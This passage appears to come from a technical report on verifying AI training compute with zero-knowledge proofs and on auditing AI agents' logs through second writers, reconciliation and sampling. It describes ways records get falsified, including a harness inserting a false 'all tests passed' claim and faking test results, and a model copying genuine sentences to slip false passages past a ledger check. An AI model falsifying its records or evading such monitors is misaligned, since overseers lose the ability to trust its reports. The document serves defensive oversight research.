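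Anthropic doesn't obviously gain from the correction. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which could bring more of its own models under regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Even a perfect proof of how much computing power a training run used is only as useful as the threshold it is checked against. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that agreements that monitor only the largest clusters may miss strong models if those models need less computing power than outsiders assumed.

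Other claims are about data and procedure, for example that the training text did not include a publisher's books or that a run used no reinforcement learning.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the verifier has to confirm both that declared training went as the developer says and that the developer did no undeclared training in known or hidden data centers. Cryptographic proofs mainly help with declared training. To find undeclared runs, the paper also suggests power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work.

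### Proving a fine-tuning step

Engineers have so far proved training steps for large language models only in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data. A popular method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its two rank-8 LoRA matrices have 65,536 in total.

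*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, presented the first system that proves LoRA steps for large language models were computed correctly. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and hides the weights and the training data. On models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

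Each of those steps used a single training example, but real fine-tuning uses larger batches. For the slowest model, the proof and commitments for one step take 803 seconds, so 1,000 such steps would occupy one chip for more than nine days. That may be acceptable for a hospital that wants evidence of how a contractor adapted its model, but a developer that fine-tunes models every day would need many more chips.

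Freezing the original weights saves time because the developer can reuse commitments to them. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on inputs of 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time spent opening commitments to those weights stayed at about 12 seconds, while the work for intermediate values grew roughly tenfold. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, every weight changes at every step, so the developer can't reuse old commitments.

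*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines the proofs of individual training steps into one certificate for the whole run. The certificate shows that the released model was trained from a public starting model, using a declared training program and a dataset that the developer had committed to. The developer can also commit to a quota, for example that at most 10% of the examples in each pass come from one source, and the proof enforces it. However, the quota relies on the dataset's source labels, so a pirated book labeled "licensed" would count as licensed.

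The reported time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step looks much shorter than VeriLoRA's, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used. The system also replaces some of the model's arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. These raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

### Certifying the finished model

Proving every step of a long run multiplies the work by the number of steps. zkLLMPoT, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, released in October, avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs:

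1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical text, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the finished model's weights, known as a checkpoint.
3. The auditor chooses the test text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights gave the stated result.

The order matters because a developer that saw the text first could train the model on it. The auditor learns the result but not the weights. In an earlier study that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the probability the model typically gave the right token rose from about 27% to 37%. An auditor could therefore use this kind of check to tell whether a developer had adapted its model to medicine.

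| System | What the proof certifies | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 122–249 seconds, plus commitments | Under 4 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A whole fine-tuning run | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's result on chosen text | 41–59 seconds for 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion | Under 0.5 seconds |

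Liang and colleagues calculated the zkLLMPoT times by benchmarking the model's main operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results. The times are not measurements of complete proofs of a real model.

The certificate also doesn't show how the developer got the weights. The developer could have used ten times the declared computing power, trained on pirated books or copied a competitor's model, and the proof would still pass. The publisher could ask for the loss on a page of its own book, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model memorized the page. A normal loss would not prove that the developer left the book out of training, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

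This weaker statement may still help with one current proposal. Kaplan describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits to how low the loss of their pre-trained models may fall, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A zkLLMPoT proof could confirm the loss of a committed checkpoint, but a developer could hide that it had crossed a limit by committing to an older or deliberately weakened checkpoint and keeping the better one secret. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence about the training run itself.

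### A design for whole training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to get that evidence in June 2026. Their design targets the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It works as follows:

1. The developer makes its training software reproducible to the last bit. Chips round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The developer therefore fixes the order.
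2. Before training, the developer publishes H(H(specification) ‖ dataset root ‖ initial weights root). The specification describes one complete training step, and its contents stay secret.
3. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the specification, which ties the published hash to a program that really runs.
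4. During training, the chips hash intermediate values at six points in each layer of the model and add the Merkle roots to a hash chain. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, so a run of that size would produce 756 roots per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of numbers.
5. Network taps, devices that the auditor owns and attaches to the cables between the machines, hash the traffic that passes.
6. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.
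7. For each challenged step, the developer loads the stored weights, runs the step again and makes a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the chosen numbers lie under the published roots, that the arithmetic between them is correct, and that any numbers sent between machines match the tap's hashes.

Without the taps, the developer could invent a small training run, publish hashes of made-up but consistent numbers, and use the machines for a larger run. Suppose the developer declares that the first machine multiplied the inputs 2 and 1 by the weights 3 and 4, and sent the sum, 10, to the second machine. The tap records a hash of the number that was sent. If the machine had used the weights 3 and 5 instead, it would have sent 11, and the declared 10 would not match the tap's record.

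Where the auditor can't install taps, the developer's own network cards could hash the traffic and attest to the software they run. Many clusters already have such cards, but the auditor has to trust them, as with any trusted hardware.

For a computing threshold, the developer also publishes an upper limit at the start, and every proof updates a running total that has to stay below that limit. A developer has few ways to hide computing power. If it trains a model with larger weight matrices than it declared, the Merkle tree of the weights has the wrong shape. If it uses extra data, some batches contain examples that are not under the dataset root. If it runs extra steps, the tap counts more exchanges between machines than the chain has steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only these points would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run.

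The developer can use the same commitments to prove claims about data. For instance, it could prove that a public classifier flags less than 1% of a random sample from the dataset, without showing the auditor any of the text.

### From 500,000-fold to 10 percent

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the extra cost of training at 2 to 10% for a $100 million run like Llama 3.1's. They also cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring the same run to about $50 trillion.

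The two estimates differ mainly because the new design proves much less. The earlier figure is for proving the whole computation. In the new design, the chips train almost as usual, and the developer later proves a sample of the numbers in a sample of the steps. A proof covering all the layers of one step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The proposed mix of 10,000 small challenges, several hundred medium ones and ten full steps would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget. Challenging all 100,000 steps in full would cost about $1.4 billion, fourteen times the cost of training, and would still only sample the numbers within each step.

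The sampling is good enough to check a claim about total computing power, because a developer has to falsify many steps to hide a large amount. It is much weaker for the publisher's question, because one book might appear in only a few steps, and a thousand random challenges in a run of 100,000 steps would probably miss them.

The designs also differ in the arithmetic they prove. Older systems work with a rounded copy of the model, and over 100,000 steps the rounding errors could add up and produce a different model. The new design encodes the chips' own rounding rules, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

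The estimate of 2 to 10% rests on limited measurements. Most of this overhead comes from fixing the order of additions, which slowed training by 1.6% on texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% on texts of 8,192. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this on eight chips with a 7-billion-parameter model, about a sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1. Large runs usually also split single matrix multiplications among the chips inside a machine. Making the results of these split multiplications reproducible with existing software cuts communication speed between the chips by 64% or more. The proposed remedy is custom software that nobody has yet tested in a full run.

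Storage could also cost more than estimated. The estimate is based on 81 terabytes, enough for the weights from the latest 100 steps. If the auditor could challenge any of 100,000 steps, the developer would have to keep 81 petabytes or recompute old steps from occasional saved copies. The auditor could instead challenge each stretch of the run before the developer deletes the weights from that stretch, but the paper doesn't fully work out the security of that version.

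### What still has to be built

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, if work on thirteen open problems goes well. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass. VeriLoRA does this for LoRA in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has done it for a full language model in the arithmetic chips use. The first goal is a model with a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign.

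The taps don't exist in the required form either. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and the auditor would need a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the model. Xia and colleagues found no published design for a network card that commits to a model's numbers as they pass through. The security analysis also assumes that the developer doesn't collude with whoever controls the tap.

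Honest developers could also fail the check, because chips occasionally make silent errors. A run the size of Llama 3.1's might contain 100 to 1,000 of them. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failed challenges count as a violation. If they allow too many, a developer can pass off cheating as hardware errors.

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include many of today's largest models. In these, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only some 32 billion for each token. The design assumes that the specification fixes the whole computation in advance, but the router selects experts during the run. The developer would have to commit to those selections as well and prove that the router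 made them correctly.

Reinforcement learning is also missing. Here the model writes its own training examples, and a program or another model scores them, so a proof has to cover the writing, the random seeds and the scoring. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Reinforcement learning matters a great deal for safety because, as Kaplan notes, it teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

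Taps also miss traffic inside a node, which is a single machine that typically holds eight chips. One machine can't do much alone, since eight H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, a four-hundredth of the EU threshold. But a cluster has thousands of machines, and in reinforcement learning each may spend much of its time generating examples on its own. The tap would record only what each machine sends to the others afterward. Runs that span several data centers are also harder to tap, because different companies may control the cables between the sites.

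Even a complete set of proofs for pre-training would not stop a developer from moving the weights to an unmonitored data center and training them further. A verifier could detect this by requiring proofs that the deployed model's answers come from the final weights of the checked run. Most commercial models would fail this test today, because their developers change the weights after pre-training through reinforcement learning, which the design can't yet check.

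## Testing whether a sealed record is complete and true

In state E, the last of Zhao's worked cases, the agent's signed March log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. Zhao gives three possible explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server holds no grant for the fourth email, so if the agent sent it, the agent probably broke policy P-7. The auditor can't establish that the agent sent it, because the gateway recorded only the shared account. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have reached a verdict.

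### Why a better seal would not help

Zhao proves that the operator could not have closed this gap by sealing its log more carefully. The argument compares two possible histories of March:

1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, and both have valid grants. In the other, it also sends email *c*, which has no grant, and the operator leaves *c* out of the log.
2. The log has the same entries in both histories, so it also has the same hashes, signatures and published roots.
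3. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict in both cases.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the hidden email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other. The only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Even if the operator anchored the log every minute or bought a qualified timestamp, the two histories would still look alike, because the log would contain the same entries in both. A zero-knowledge proof about the log has the same limit. To support a claim about every email, the auditor needs a record that would differ between the two histories, such as the gateway's log, which would list *c*.

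The proof assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent writer is accurate and outside the operator's control. Invented entries would make the operator's log even less useful, but operator influence over the independent writer would be a more serious problem, because the remedy depends on that writer. Zhao notes that an independent record is necessary but not sufficient, since an email might bypass the gateway.

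Designers of sealing systems generally accept this limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of the Flight Recorder. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI-assisted work and data processing, assumes the software records events honestly rather than trying to verify that the entries are true.

### Entries lost in a crash

A log can be incomplete even when everybody is honest. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks permission to refund $450. A policy service allows the refund and the agent issues it, but the service's database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When the database restarts, the hash chain still verifies because only its end is missing.

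Shaw reproduced this failure with a real policy service. Many databases can save time by confirming a write before the data reaches the disk. With that setting, crashes erased seven decisions that the service had already sent out, at least one in each of five runs. Every chain still passed its check. Shaw found the losses because the program making the requests kept its own list of the answers it received.

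The remedy is to write each decision to disk before answering, and to give no answer if the write fails. Shaw tested this design in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, full disks and broken network connections. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a requester received was in the chain. On Shaw's laptop, the service could handle about 58 decisions per second for each customer organization, while the March agent takes one action every 27 seconds.

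The guarantee also depends on what the agent does when its request for permission gets no answer. By default, the product that Shaw tested lets the action go ahead and notes that nobody checked it, so an operator that wants a complete record of decisions has to change the setting. Even then, the chain doesn't show which actions took place. In the tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the requester and 4,548 arrived after its deadline, so an auditor can't treat a recorded permission as evidence that the agent acted on it.

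### False records with valid seals

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider can check AI agents' records. The harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes these records, and it was the only writer in all sixteen agent frameworks examined. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept only a log that the harness wrote.

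They then added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider falsify its record while it was running. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it added a statement that the model had never written, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 false records because it had sealed exactly what aider wrote.

Records also lost content without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, or one with a disallowed setting, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for another. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, these rejections and a few unexplained losses left gaps in 19 records, which together lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls.

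Most of the missing calls presumably had no effect, since SWE-agent rejected them without running them. They still matter to an auditor checking what the model tried to do. If a model attempted something forbidden as one of three calls in a single reply, the saved record would not show the attempt. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

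### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues gave the records to three language models and a group of volunteers, because a careful reader might notice problems that a seal can't reveal. The records came from five harnesses working on fourteen programming tasks. The models understood the records well and correctly named the fault that the agent was trying to fix in 74 to 91% of runs.

The readers were much worse at noticing tampering. Dai and colleagues made copies of 115 records and changed each copy in one place by deleting, rewriting or inserting a passage. Each reader saw one version at a time and had to decide whether somebody had altered it.

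| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

False alarms make these models hard to use when tampering is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 records were false, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 5 of them, along with about 50 genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 8 or 9 of the false records, but also about 416 genuine ones.

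Omissions were especially hard to spot. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did flag all 14 records with the invented statement about tests. Stronger models may read more closely, but they can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

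The models also overrated their evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and label those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share of quotations they labeled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check supported. An auditor who asks a model to review a log should therefore not rely on the model's account of how well the log supports its conclusions.

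### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then added a separate program that kept a second record, a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. The harness could not edit this ledger.

Another program compared the ledger with the harness's record. It treated any ledger message missing from the record as an omission, and any recorded message that wasn't in the ledger as an invention or a rewrite.

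For the main test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before making the records. They ran three harnesses a total of 84 times with GPT-5.5, altered copies of 66 records, and had the comparison program check each record without access to its original. The program caught 64 of the 66 alterations. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records for invented text, and it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

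Results were similar for two more harnesses under the same rules. The comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations, though five of those detections counted only after Dai and colleagues corrected how they read one harness's files. It found no invented text in 56 unaltered records.

An earlier test shows why it was important to set the rules before reading the records. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions planned in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms were harmless and came from the last tool result of a run, which the harness records but never sends to the model. Dai and colleagues wrote further exceptions after reading the records, and the number of false alarms fell to 1. An operator that could write its own exceptions after seeing the results could hide real tampering in the same way.

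They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one false passage into each of 100 records. In 65 attempts the model wrote new text, and all 65 failed. In the other 35 it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 passed because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. They then limited how often a record could reuse the same ledger entry, and all 50 attempts in a second round failed, but the revised check also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

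In the hardest test, the harness changed failed software tests to passes before either the model or the record received the results. The model's messages and the record then agreed, but both were wrong. The ledger also held each program's exit code, a number returned when the program finishes that shows whether it succeeded. The exit codes revealed the false results in all 11 runs where they occurred and raised no alarm in 14 runs with unaltered results. For the same reason, a mail gateway should hash each attachment itself. If it copied the hash from the agent's log, the two records would agree even when the log was false.

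These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, on machines whose operator was honest. Tests with long-running office agents, or with an operator that has something to hide, would be more relevant to the March dispute.

### Naming a second writer

Zhao recommends that standards require each deployment to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely. The operator in the running example could arrange this as follows:

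| Action | Possible second writer | Fields to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The mail gateway or the recipient's mail server | Message number, recipient, attachment hash, time, sending program |
| Getting permission | The authorization server | Grant number, approver, recipient, attachment hash, time |
| Calling the model | The model's provider | Hashes of the request and the reply, time |
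| Running a program or changing a file | A monitor that the agent can't edit | Program name, exit code, file hash |
| Calling an outside service | The service | A signed receipt |

The choice of fields in a log matters as much as the choice of writer. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough detail to reconstruct it. Its example is a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. The gateway in state E had a similar fault, because it recorded the fourth email but not which program sent it.

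Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should also record the call. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log with witnesses. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output. The agent and the company running it can't forge a receipt because they don't have the service's signing key.

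Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing on a laptop. Each receipt is 467 bytes, so receipts for all 100,000 March actions would take up 47 megabytes. The owner could check them all in about 32 seconds.

The public log can also omit receipts. If it returns only ten of its twenty receipts, each of the ten will pass its check and the owner won't know about the rest. Figuera suggests that the owner download the whole log, or that services publish each receipt in several logs. A greater obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A large customer could give its own suppliers a reason by asking for receipts in its contracts.

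### Reconciling in both directions

To test whether the March log is complete and its entries real, the auditor compares it with the gateway's log:

1. Both writers seal their lists before either sees the other's. Otherwise, the operator could add any missing entries to its own list.
2. A program pairs the entries by message number, recipient and attachment hash, allowing for small differences between the clocks. Each entry can belong to only one pair.
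3. The auditor investigates every delivery that has no entry in the agent's log, because the log may have left it out.
4. The auditor investigates every log entry that has no delivery, because the email may never have been sent.
5. If the surviving records can't explain an unpaired entry, the auditor reports it as undecidable and names the record that would have explained it.

Comparing totals can miss a replaced entry. Suppose each log lists 2,000 external emails. The operator may have removed the email to the press address and invented a harmless one in its place, so the totals still agree. Pairing the entries leaves 1,999 pairs, one delivery with no log entry and one log entry with no delivery. Because each entry can be used only once, the operator also can't hide the removal by listing a genuine email twice.

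Some unpaired entries have innocent causes. The gateway may have rejected an email, or the agent may have sent one just before midnight on 31 March that the gateway delivered in April. The two sides should agree beforehand how to treat such cases, so that the operator can't invent an exception later to explain away an unpaired entry.

The auditor can check the logging program's and the gateway's sealed records against each other without seeing who received the emails. The two systems can share a secret key and use it to compute a code from each email's message number, recipient and attachment hash. If they put these codes in their sealed records, the auditor can compare the two lists. Without the key, the auditor can't test guesses about the recipients, but the codes still reveal how many emails there were and how many matched.

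The codes, like record hashes, match only if both writers use the same fixed format. Dai and colleagues missed four altered tool results in one test because the ledger kept line endings that SWE-agent removed. A difference in capitalization could similarly produce mismatched codes, making an honestly recorded email look both omitted and invented.

### Sampling and inspecting

A program can reconcile every email, but a person may still need to look at some of them, for instance to check that a file named "invoice" really is one. Reading all 100,000 records would take too long, so the auditor inspects a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, each draw has a chance of 1 − *f* of picking a true one. The chance that *k* draws include at least one false record is therefore

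1 − (1 − f)^k.

Ateniese's *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* uses this reasoning to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. If the company has damaged 1% of the file's blocks, checking 460 random blocks will detect the damage more than 99% of the time. Similarly, if 1% of the March records are falsified, checking 300 random records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record, as with re-running a model's outputs.

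This result depends heavily on the share of records that are false, but very little on the size of the log. A sample of 300 would work almost as well for a log of 100 million records with the same share of false ones. But if only one of the 100,000 records is false, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

| False records among 100,000 | Chance that 300 records include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at a minute per record |
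|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 | 49 hours |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 | 431 hours |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 | 1,583 hours |

The larger sample sizes in the table are below the formula's values because the auditor never draws the same record twice. If all 300 sampled records are true, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the log is false, which could still be almost 1,000 records.

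The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only 49% of them, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, the chance of catching a 1% falsification rate with 300 records drops from 95% to 77%. The auditor would need about 610 records to get back to 95%. The auditor can recognize more false records by comparing each record with something outside the log, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

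A sample drawn from the agent's log can expose false entries but not missing ones, because it can't include an email that the log left out. To look for missing entries, the auditor has to start from the gateway's list and trace each delivery back to the log.

Random sampling is good at detecting repeated falsification. If an operator falsifies 0.1% of its records every month and the auditor reads 300 at random each month, the auditor has a 26% chance of catching it in any one month and about a 95% chance over ten months. Random sampling is poor at detecting a single false record, and the dispute about 6 March concerns one email, so the auditor should inspect that email directly, along with others that carry a similar risk. If the agent sent 200 emails in March to addresses it had never used before, the auditor could read them all in less than three and a half hours.

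Ateniese deals with small amounts of damage differently, by storing extra data from which the customer can rebuild missing blocks. An operator could protect its sealed log against accidental loss the same way. This doesn't help against false records, because the extra data would restore whatever the operator wrote.

### Collusion and unrecorded routes

The second writer may be less independent than it looks. In Zhao's case, the company's identity team supplies the authorization server's log and its IT department supplies the gateway's. Zhao's proof assumes that such teams are independent of the team that runs the agent, but they all report to the same management. A director who wanted to hide the email of 6 March could tell both teams to delete it from their logs.

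A writer outside the company is therefore better, especially one whose interests differ from the operator's. Financial auditors follow the same principle when they ask third parties to confirm transactions. For the March emails, the recipient's mail server could provide a third record. Model providers may also keep copies of calls that can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their main test, and each one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so an operator that wants to rely on such copies should find out in advance what its provider keeps.

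Figuera points out that a service could also collude with the operator and sign false receipts. An action that involves several services is harder to fake, because the operator would need a matching receipt from each.

Both records may omit an action. If the agent pasted a confidential document into a form on a website, the mail gateway would have nothing to record. If the operator's log also left it out, the two email records would still match. Figuera describes the same problem with receipts, since an agent that contacts no participating service leaves an empty trail, just like an idle one.

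The best protection is to block the other routes. In their main test, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to an isolated network whose only exit was through the program that kept the ledger, and no connection bypassed it in 84 runs. The operator could do the same for the March agent, but the customer would need evidence that the restriction was in force all month. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on trusted hardware to provide that evidence. Network taps like those proposed for training clusters could also count traffic that neither writer reported.

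### What the second writer gets to see

A second writer can undermine the privacy that sealing was meant to protect. The ledger in the *Hearsay* tests contained the full text of the agent's conversations with the model. It needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and Dai and colleagues' version used 2.78 times as much. An operator that kept such a ledger for the March agent would have a second copy of its customers' names, contracts and medical details to protect.

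Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limit who can see them and for how long. For policy P-7, the gateway could keep the recipient and a hash of the attachment, and discard the text of the email. An investigator could still use this record to discover that an email is missing, but would have to find its text elsewhere.

In Figuera's design, anyone can still see which service signed an encrypted receipt and a reference to the agent's access token. A competitor could therefore count how often an agent used a particular service, and might guess what it was working on.

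Mail gateways and model providers raise fewer new concerns because they already handle the contents. An operator can often avoid showing the data to anyone new by choosing its second writers from the companies and systems already involved in an action.

### What an early seal can still do

Reconciliation depends on sealing. If the operator could still edit its March log in April, it could add the fourth email after learning what the gateway had recorded.

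A seal also forces a dishonest operator to lie early. With hourly anchors, the operator has at most an hour to decide whether to leave out the email of 6 March, but the customer won't complain until April. The agent averages 134 actions an hour, and the operator usually doesn't know which of them will later cause trouble. To be safe, the operator would have to falsify many records, which makes a sample or a second writer more likely to expose the fraud.

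A log that only the operator wrote is weak evidence in the operator's favor, but it can be strong evidence against the operator, whose later explanations have to fit what was sealed. Suppose the operator says in April that the authorization server had approved the email, but the sealed entry from 6 March mentions a confirmation in the chat window and no grant. The entry can't prove what happened, but it shows that the operator's explanation doesn't match its own record from that day.

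Sealing records helps whistleblowers in particular. An employee who copies a damaging record, its random number and its inclusion proof can later show a regulator that the operator sealed that exact record, and when. The operator can't then dismiss the copy as a forgery. The same check would expose a record invented by an employee with a grudge.

A judge can also order the operator to produce record 5 and have an expert check it against the published root. If the operator claims to have lost the record, the root and the record count still show that it existed, and the judge can ask why the operator didn't keep it.

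Seals also protect an honest operator's earlier entries from intruders, even before an outside service issues receipts or a customer runs a gateway.

In some disputes, two sealed logs can be checked against each other. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a case in which one company's agent delegates a task to another's, and the result causes harm. If both companies sealed their logs at the time, a court can compare their separate records of the request, and neither company can change its record after seeing the other's.
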